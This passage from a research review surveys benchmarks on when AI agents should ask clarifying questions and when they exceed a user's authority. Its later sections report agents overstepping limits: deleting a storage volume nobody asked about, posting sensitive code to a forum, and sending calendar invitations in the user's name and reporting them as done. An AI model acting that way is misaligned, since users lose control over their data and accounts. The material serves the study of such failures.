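| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

Success rose by 32 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues compare models by dividing the rise in success by the number of questions asked. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. A language-model judge also found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question. The judge most often flagged Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little, in 31% of its runs that contained a question.

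Asking often helped on code repair. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% without the tool to 91% with it. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and scored 72%, about the same as without the tool. It is therefore fair to say GPT-5.2 asks too often on some kinds of work, but not all.

Answers helped most when the missing information was essential. On the MCP-Atlas requests that agents had consistently failed without this information, every model gained 44 to 62 points. On the benign requests, where agents could infer what was missing, the change ranged from a 10-point loss to a 10-point gain, but with only 20 such requests, 10 points is two tasks. Agents also inferred missing context well on MCP-Atlas, where they solved 75% to 92% of the 12 requests of this kind without asking.

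Pu and colleagues then changed the information about the user's time in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column shows the increase in the average share of task checkpoints passed when the model could ask the user questions.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
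| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

With the busy user, the 124 questions added about 0.13 points each. Increasing the number of questions from 186 to 266 added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. The agent also asked more when it mattered, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. A short note about the user's availability and when to ask was enough to make this model consider the burden of asking, at least roughly.

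### Deciding to ask and using the answer

An agent may fail on a vague request because it asked no questions or because it misused a good answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated these two problems in *Ambig-SWE*. They used GPT-4o to shorten 500 software bug reports, removing details such as error messages and code, and gave the full reports to a simulated user.

In one experiment where the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These figures may be slightly too high because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing.

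In another experiment, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, while a strong one described asking as critical to success.

| Model | Shortened reports without a question, neutral → strong prompt | Full reports with a needless question, neutral → strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
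| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more about both full and underspecified bug reports. Sonnet 3.5 still became better overall at telling the two apart, with its accuracy rising from 60% to 76%, but only Sonnet 4 made fewer errors on both. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixed bugs from full reports about as well as Sonnet 4, so a lack of coding skill does not explain why it never asked. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns and may have missed later ones.

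The models also differed in how they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about four questions per task, mostly about how the software should behave. When the prompt forced it to ask, Qwen asked six questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code, but obtained only slightly more information. After a user told it which files to change, it sometimes searched for them again. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting the bug would not know.

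These models are all old now, but the experiments still show why a single success rate can mislead. Sonnet 4 used answers well when it had to ask questions, but with a neutral prompt it asked no questions for 44% of the incomplete reports.

### Asking the right question

Some users start with only a rough idea of what they want, so one missing detail won't settle the request. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied whether models can work out the intended task through conversation. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden; here, the hidden part is the user's goal.)

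A simulated user who wanted a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy." The model could talk with the user for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. In a separate thread, the researchers had it rank 15 similar candidate tasks, including the real one. The model succeeded if it ranked the real task first when it committed. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

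The 14 models had average success rates of 22.0% on shopping tasks, 27.6% on professional work and 32.2% on tasks in a computer terminal. When the researchers stated exactly what the user wanted, all the models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, so the models might do better in normal use.

The GPT-5.4 models usually committed after one or two turns. Longer conversations alone were not enough, since Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns and still identified only 15.8% of the shopping tasks.

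Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant. These people identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. The 48% can't be compared with the 22% to 32% above, because the people worked with only five products and the simulated user opened with a more specific request. With so few sessions, the people's lead over the best model could be chance, but their lead over the median model is less likely to be.

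A follow-up test helps explain that lead. When the researchers gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and had them rank the products, the models' median score rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's. The models could identify the product from the answers but had not asked the questions that would have produced them.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested newer models on 74 browser tasks, such as planning a trip or hiring a freelancer. A language model played users of different ages, education levels and expertise, and rewrote each task in that user's words. The rewritten requests could omit requirements, add new ones or ask the agent to stop for a review. The agent could ask up to five questions. Across nine models, task completion averaged 68.9% with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

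Users left out more when they wanted information than when they wanted the agent to act. Yet GPT-6 Astra asked a question in only 23.0% of the runs where users wanted information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in fewer than 5%. These percentages include runs in which the user left nothing out, so they don't show how often an agent failed to ask when it needed to.

Agents asked more questions on tasks that included an action, mostly to confirm the action when the user had requested a review. Of the 609 questions, 24% targeted a requirement that the user had omitted, 53% concerned one already stated, and 23% concerned neither. Some questions about stated requirements may still have been worthwhile. For example, asking "Shall I send this offer now?" can prevent an expensive mistake, even though it adds nothing to the specification.

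The researchers also reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask at least one question before acting. Completion of the rewritten requests did not improve (42.1%, compared with 43.4% before), and the runs took 9.5 more steps on average. Asking could help only to a limited extent because, among the runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on a stated requirement but got it wrong.

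### Why agents ask too little or too much

One explanation for why agents ask too few questions is that training and tests reward them only for finishing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct result and nobody is available to answer questions. A guess that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 points on average, while a question earns nothing. The agent therefore scores higher by guessing, even if a wrong guess would be disastrous for a real user.

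Elfeki and colleagues argue that current benchmarks don't reward asking, since they supply complete instructions and give a lucky guess the same score as a result the agent confirmed with the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly to complete tasks don't learn to use a user's answers. Neither study tested its explanation. Elfeki's and Dai's teams each improved a model's behaviour through further training, which shows that training can change how a model asks, but not that earlier training caused the problem. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model, some with a user to question and some without, and compare how often they ask.

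Other causes probably contribute. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models had a tool for asking but rarely noticed the gaps, so changing the reward for asking might not have been enough on its own. The busy-user experiment shows that instructions also matter, and in the earlier DevOps tests, the same model asked three times as often under one harness as under another.

Asking too many questions has received less study, perhaps because most tests don't penalise it. If a simulated user answers instantly and the score counts only success, a needless question doesn't lower the agent's score. Training on such a score could teach the agent to ask whenever it can. A prompt that strongly encourages questions can have a similar effect on a model that can't recognise a complete request, as it did with Llama.

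### When a question costs more than it helps

The person answering may be supervising several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this case, in which a question about one task takes attention that another task may need more. Searching longer on one task can then be worthwhile because it leaves the person free for the others. An agent that does ask can continue with other parts of its work while it waits, so the delay holds up less of that work.

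Counting questions does not fully capture what they cost the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also charges for questions that are hard to read and for those whose answers are unlikely to be useful. It scores a run τ as

U_λ(τ) = R(τ) − λA(τ),

where *R* is the reward for the result, *A* is the total cost to the user's attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. A user in a meeting would have a higher λ than one watching the agent work. Users may also simply stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) models users who can decline further questions, so an agent that starts with trivial ones may never get to the important one.

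Users also give poor answers. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year a trip was for, and all four users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, while the run with the original instruction, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question about action tasks that already had complete instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, but this is a net loss of only four tasks out of 36, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

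A language model gave these bad answers, whereas a real traveller would usually know the year of the trip. The simulated users in HiL-Bench and LHAW have the opposite flaw, because they hold the exact missing detail and supply it whenever the agent asks properly. Experiments with such users probably overstate the benefit of asking, while PersonaCUABench may understate it. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) falls in between, because it has the intended meaning of its request but dismisses any question that its background information can't answer.

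Many gaps don't need a question, and some people who write vague requests want the agent to decide. An agent that asks them about every choice hands back the work they wanted to delegate.

For the sales report, the agent could check the financial year on the company's finance page, tidy a copy and prepare the email without disturbing the manager. It could then send her the draft with one message: "This covers July to September and will go to these 12 people. OK to send?" The judge in Pu and colleagues' study often marked down messages that combined several questions, and in HiL-Bench, such a message would get an answer to only one part. But one message covering both points would probably disturb someone in a meeting less than two separate messages.

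## Methods that teach agents when and what to ask

Current models can easily write a message like the one to the manager, but recognising that it is needed is harder. Developers have tried to improve this by changing the harness and the prompt, using separate models to write the questions, and further training the agent's own model.

### A tool for asking and an agent that looks for gaps

The smallest change is to give the agent a tool for asking questions and instructions on when to use it. For example, Pu and colleagues used a prompt that stressed precision and mentioned the tool but let the agent decide whether to use it.

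*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tried stronger instructions on HiL-Bench, whose tasks contain gaps that only a person can fill. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity have built-in question tools, but the agents rarely used them, partly because some harnesses discourage questions after planning. The researchers added a second tool, written guidance on when and how to ask, and reminders in the system prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 then solved 53% of tasks in at least one of three runs, up from 7%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 3% to 15%.

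Wording that helped one harness did little for the other. When the agents were told they must ask or fail, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Claude Code improved more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if the code might contain the answer, which raised its pass@3 by a relative 22%.

Forbidding the agent to infer answers does no harm in HiL-Bench, but in the sales report example it would make the agent ask the manager about the financial year instead of checking the finance page.

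*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits the work between two agents. A main agent explores and edits the code, while an "intent agent" reads the run's history and looks for missing information.

They tested this on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with details left out. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Setup | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Shortened issue, unable to ask | 54.8% |
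| Shortened issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Shortened issue, main agent and intent agent | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% |

The first and last figures come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper. The first version of *Ask or Assume?* reported 70.8% for the full issue. Being able to ask added 6.4 points, and dividing the work added another 8.2.

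The pair also asked selectively, with about three questions on each of 344 issues and none on the other 156. It resolved 66% of the issues it asked about. Judging from the totals, the agent that couldn't ask resolved only about 44% of those same issues. Of the 156 issues the pair didn't ask about, it resolved 120, and the agent that couldn't ask resolved 121. Asking might have helped the pair resolve some of the 36 it failed.

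An intent agent doesn't guarantee that the system will ask so sparingly. With Kimi K2.6, the same design also resolved 69.4% of issues, but it asked questions on 87% of issues and averaged 8.7 questions per issue. The clearer advantage is that the pair asks earlier. With Claude, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, when it had more work to redo, while the pair asked 85% in the early and middle stages.

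### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A single confidence score hides the reason for an agent's doubt. A shopping agent may be unsure because twelve shirts look alike, or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev therefore has the model report two numbers at every step:

1. The model reasons about the current state.
2. It rates *request uncertainty*, *u*, from 0 (one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing), and explains the rating.
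3. It proposes an action and rates its *action confidence*, *c*, the chance that the action helps.
4. If *u* is at least 0.5, it asks for clarification instead of acting.

Both numbers stay in the history for later steps. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with models that developers can access only through a paid interface.

Matsnev tested it with five models on 100 shopping tasks from WebShop and 100 household tasks from ALFWorld, after removing details from half of each set. Two simpler prompts produced only a confidence score, and one of them kept that score in the history. Both also told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. F1 works as in Ask-F1, but here it measures whether the agent asked on the right tasks. These are averages across the five models:

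| Prompt | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: right decision to ask or not | Shopping: success | Household: F1 | Household: right decision | Household: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 32% | 10.0% | 0.39 | 58% | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% | 0.50 | 63% | 41.1% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.68 | 68% | 37.3% |

The two-score prompt has the best F1 in both settings, but F1 overstates performance here. An agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall) while making the right decision only half the time. Measured against that baseline, the method distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones reasonably well in the household tasks but, on average, not at all in the shopping tasks. Results varied by model, and GLM-4.7 made the right decision on 72% of the shopping tasks.

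Better detection didn't lead to more completed tasks either, even though asking for clarification revealed the full goal. With DeepSeek-v3.2, the success rate on household tasks fell from 54.0% with one score to 22.9% with two. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent debated at length whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action, and calls this "capability dilution". Across all five test sets, including three without added gaps, average success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance.

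The ratings are also unreliable. The models' reported confidence was higher than their success rates justified, and raising the threshold for *u* from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the average shopping F1 from 0.46 to 0.29.

Tool definitions give a firmer basis for measuring uncertainty. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, measures uncertainty over the possible values of a tool's arguments. The quarter argument in the send_report tool, for example, has four possible values. The method also keeps what the user wants separate from what the model predicts. According to Matsnev, training with this approach raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

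### Choosing the most informative question

Once an agent has a list of possible readings, it can calculate which question would narrow the list most. The entropy of the readings, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability of each reading. Suppose the sales request could refer to two quarters and two teams, and all four combinations are equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

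| Question to the manager | Readings left after the answer | Average entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calendar or fiscal quarter?" | Two, whatever she says | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Do you mean the fiscal quarter and the regional team?" | One if yes (chance 1/4), three if no (chance 3/4) | 3/4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| "Could you say more?", if she only repeats herself | Four | 2 bits | 0 |

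The question that splits the readings evenly is the best of the three. Unlike the value-of-information rule, this measure doesn't account for how much the answer matters. A question about two equally likely file formats also provides 1 bit, even if the manager doesn't care about the format.

Most requests don't come with a complete list of readings. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* therefore uses the idea as a training reward. The researchers know the user's true goal, *G\**, and measure how much more likely it looks to the model after a question *Q* and a reply *A*, given the earlier history *x*:

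reward = [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)] / L.

*L* is the length of the goal in tokens, which keeps long goals from dominating. Not asking earns zero, and a useless question can earn less because the exchange adds distracting text.

One method trains a small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read the results of the agent's tool calls and decide whether to ask the user a question. The agent itself stays unchanged. During training, the simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward with vague requests like "tell me more".

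The questioner was trained on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% without a questioner to 27.3% with the trained one. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the questioner, success was 23.0%, although that model stepped in more than twice as often as the trained one. These averages give the two domains equal weight. If every task counts equally, the gain falls from 3.7 points to about 2.6, because most of the tasks are retail, where success rose by only 1.4 points.

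The researchers also tried other rewards with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Success was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the information-gain reward. It was only 12.8% when they rewarded the likelihood of the goal after the reply without subtracting the likelihood before it. When a language model judged the quality of the questions, success was 13.2%, so a question can evidently sound good without helping. The same agent solved only 18% of tasks when it had the user's full goal, so unclear requests caused few of its failures.

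### Asking what users can answer

An informative question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions before a coding agent starts work. They rewarded questions for being relevant and for being answerable by the user.

Researchers removed different kinds of information from software issues to learn which kinds mattered. Agents' success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened versions. Error messages were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but this ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

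To learn which questions users can answer, researchers compared questions whose answers appeared in the original issue with those whose answers didn't. Someone reporting a bug can usually say which web address appears in an error message, but not what state the software's cache manager is in.

The coding agent resolved 36.8% of 500 shortened issues when given CLARITI's questions and the replies, the same as with questions from GPT-5. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. However, the original issue is only a rough guide to what a real user knows, because they may know more than they wrote or later forget some of it.

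### Training the agent itself

Elfeki and colleagues trained the agent's own model, Qwen3 32B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training favours the behaviour that earned more reward. Ask-F1 is a single score for a whole run, so it says little about which questions helped. They used a more detailed reward:

reward = 0.3 × (questions that fill a new gap) − 0.1 × (all other questions) + (gaps filled / all gaps).

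Compared with Ask-F1, this reward favours asking more questions. In a task with four gaps, one question that fills one gap gives an Ask-F1 of 40% and earns a reward of 0.55. Sixteen questions that fill all four gaps give the same Ask-F1 but earn 1.00. This preference is reasonable for a model that asks too few questions, but would be rather unsuitable for one that asks too many.

The researchers trained separate versions of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks per domain. Precision, recall and pass@3 all rose, although the paper shows the gains in a chart without stating their size. Because precision rose, the model had not just learned to ask more questions. Training on either domain also improved questions in the other, but by smaller amounts.

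Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But it may have learned something simpler, to look for several things to ask about, which would transfer just as well because every HiL-Bench task has more than one gap. Testing the trained model on tasks without gaps would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had learned only the simpler habit would still ask questions.

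*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that includes clear requests in training. It trains a model to answer questions about tables and texts. The model can think, ask the user a question, or answer. It earns three rewards, one of which is for the accuracy of its final answer.

One rewards useful questions. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer, *y\**, with the user's reply in the history and again with the reply removed:

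gain = log P(y\* | history with reply) − log P(y\* | history without reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.42.

The other concerns the decision to ask. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. It gains nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

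In one example, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward from a table covering 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", and when the user repeated the question, it answered 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

Li and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial reports. Answer quality is the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match:

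| Version | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask or answer | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus the reward for useful questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus the reward for the decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both added rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

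The prompted model asked questions more often when requests were clear than when they were ambiguous. Example conversations improved its answers, but the model never asked questions. Rewarding the decision of whether to ask accounts for most of the increase in questions, and adding a reward for useful questions improved the answers further. The model trained with the full method also asked questions in response to a quarter of the clear requests. Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, so the rewards don't inherently cause unnecessary questions.

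Freezing the copy of the model that scores the questions seems to matter. When the model being trained scored its own questions, answer quality fell to 0.607. The information-gain questioner for τ-bench also scored its own questions, but its training was stable, so the problem may depend on the setup. Li and colleagues ran each version only once. They tested CIGAsk on question answering with models of at most 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well it would work for an agent that edits files over hundreds of steps.

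### Simulated users, artificial gaps and labels

These results depend on who answers the questions. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification revealed the whole original goal, so the wording of the question made no difference. The other studies mostly used stricter simulated users, such as HiL-Bench's, which answers only targeted questions. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a scripted user whose replies can be partial or introduce a new ambiguity. The script makes the test repeatable, but its replies may not match what real users would say.

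Li and colleagues tested how much accurate replies matter by replacing their simulated user, GPT-4o, with weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well. With a 3-billion-parameter model, answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's intent only once. In one mismatch, it named research and development when the user meant selling and administrative expenses. A model that receives bad answers in training may therefore learn that asking isn't worthwhile, and real users who answer hastily could have the same effect.

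Another weakness is that the gaps are made by deleting text. One of Matsnev's household tasks asks the agent to "put a mug somewhere", which makes the missing location fairly obvious, whereas an ambiguous phrase such as "last quarter" looks complete. Deletion also guarantees that a single correct answer exists and that the simulated user knows it, while a real manager may not have decided who should get the report.

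Some artificial gaps are more realistic. Vijayvargiya and colleagues based theirs on 112 real issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that *ClarEval*'s ambiguous requests scored 4.12 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

Natural wording still doesn't show how often users leave out needed information, and that frequency determines how often an agent annoys them with unnecessary questions. If half of all requests were ambiguous, 77% of the requests that CIGAsk's main model asked about would need clarification. In the financial dataset, only 16% are ambiguous, and at that rate about six in ten of the requests the model asked about would already be clear.

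The training rewards also need information that ordinary records of agents' work rarely contain. CIGAsk needs the correct answer and a label saying whether each request is ambiguous, and the information-gain questioner needs the user's true goal. HiL-Bench needs a list of the gaps in every task, which annotators wrote and other people checked in five or six rounds. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity instead of labeling it, by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. This would miss any request that the model misreads the same way every time.

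The studies of Matsnev's prompt, the information-gain questioner, the HiL-Bench training and CIGAsk all relied on simulated replies, and none included a trial with real users. Such a trial could show whether people bother to answer an agent's questions, and whether they would rather correct a draft.

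## Limits the user never stated

A limit the user never stated is the hardest gap for an agent to notice. If the manager doesn't name a file, the agent has to pick one, and if she leaves out the recipients, the email tool rejects the call. But if she never mentions a limit, the agent can overwrite the original report, copy in a customer or read the salary file in the next folder, and every tool call will succeed.

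People leave limits out because they expect others to know them already. A manager, for example, wouldn't tell a colleague to stay out of the salary file, because the manager would expect the colleague to know that. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice to people whose circumstances restrict their options, explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs.

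### Capability, permission and authority

Three different questions decide whether an agent should do something:

| Question | What settles it | In the sales-report request |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can the agent do it? | The model's skill and its tools | The agent has a tool that can email anyone |
| Permission: does the software allow it? | Access rights and settings | The mail server accepts messages from the manager's account to any address |
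| Authority: did the user authorise it? | The request, any standing instructions and what people normally expect | She asked for the report to go to the team |

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent's token gave it permission to delete a storage volume, but it had no authority to do so because nobody had asked for a deletion. An agent can also have authority without permission, as when a user authorises a change that the folder's settings block, but then it at least gets an error message.

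An agent can exceed its authority without causing harm. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent suggests some, but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Emily loses nothing important, so a test that checks only for harm would pass this run, even though she never authorised the agent to delete anything.

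### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure such behaviour. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and turned each into a task. They then created 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks.

Each task has an "authorization contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum, but the agent is not authorised to post there from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply before completing the task by reporting the correct fix.

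The agent doesn't see the list of unauthorised actions, and the software doesn't block those actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. It can also contact a simulated user, who refuses any unauthorised action the agent proposes but never warns it unprompted.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses. These 24 configurations each attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The next table compares the rates under different conditions:

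| Condition | Exceeded authority | Compared with | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Task completed | 19.1% | Task not completed | 19.7% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions in the environment | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% | It did not | 21.6% |

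Completing a task therefore doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. The rates for low and high effort were nearly equal, but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance.

Ordinary pressures to act without authorisation include an urgent item next to the assigned work, or an authorised method that takes more steps than an unauthorised one. Agents took unauthorised actions more often under these pressures than when malicious text told them to take the action or forged an approval for it. This may be because developers train models to resist planted instructions, whereas a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack.

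Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authority less often, but asking may not be the reason. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but agents may ask more often when a limit is easier to see. Many also asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an unauthorised action, the first question came after the first such action. The researchers' counts imply that in 2,034 runs the agent reached its first question without exceeding its authority, and that it exceeded it later in only 99 of these (4.9%). Early questions may therefore help more than the 14.0% suggests, although these runs had less work left after the question.

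Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority on one. Their tasks come from known failures and include pressures chosen to provoke such failures. However, the judge checked only for the unauthorised actions listed in each contract, so it may have missed others.

A test closer to everyday work found mostly mild overreach. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a model play the user for up to three more exchanges, steering each session towards a tempting situation. On a scale from 1 to 10, overreach averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for the three models tested, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. The rate of the specific behaviour being tested ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation.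 In one situation, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions about the code, and Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next model.

### Limits set by professional norms

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on limits that come from professional norms and workplace policies. The paper defines an agent's authority by the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long its effects may last. "Authorization drift" occurs when an agent exceeds any of these limits while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker's influence. One type of violation is crossing an "implicit red line", which means taking a risky step that nobody has forbidden but that a reasonable professional would confirm first.

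In one task, a user asks for a poll to schedule a meeting. The agent has to share the link, close the poll once four people have voted and report the winning time, which takes three kinds of tool call. The polling service's responses also contain a field that recommends sending calendar invitations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the invitations in the user's name, saved a summary and reported both as completed work.

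The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with an authorised way to finish and tempting shortcuts. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, including these six:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
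| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more, partly because an agent that does little has few opportunities to exceed its authority. Yet most tasks did not require drift, since 86% had at least one run that finished without it and only 5% had drift in every successful run.

Cao and colleagues say their benchmark is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. A task passed their automatic check only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, and people reviewed tasks that kept failing. Some of the limits are debatable. In the poll task, the user asks for a follow-up that suits "the team's familiarity with each other", and the most common violation was looking up the voters' profiles. An assistant could reasonably think it needed to look at the profiles to do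 what the user asked. In an audit of 20 tasks, a human reviewer found the authorised path satisfactory in only 14.

Measured rates of overreach also depend on how each study defines it. Cao and colleagues count any access to data that the task clearly doesn't need, and such access was the most common type of drift for nearly every model. *Overeager Coding Agents* counts an unauthorised action only if it changes something or reads from a location marked as sensitive.

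### Knowing when not to act

An agent could avoid every unauthorised action by refusing all work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the request, environment or tools, and the agent should act on one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

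Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, getting 59.5% of pairs correct, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. The reasons for restraint included missing details and broken tools as well as limits on authority. In the high-stakes category, which is closest to this section's subject, the best score was 53.3%.

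Agents showed no extra caution when an action would change something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of runs on tasks that required a change and 62.0% of runs on tasks that only required a report. In the DevOps tests, agents acted about as often on production systems as on contained ones.

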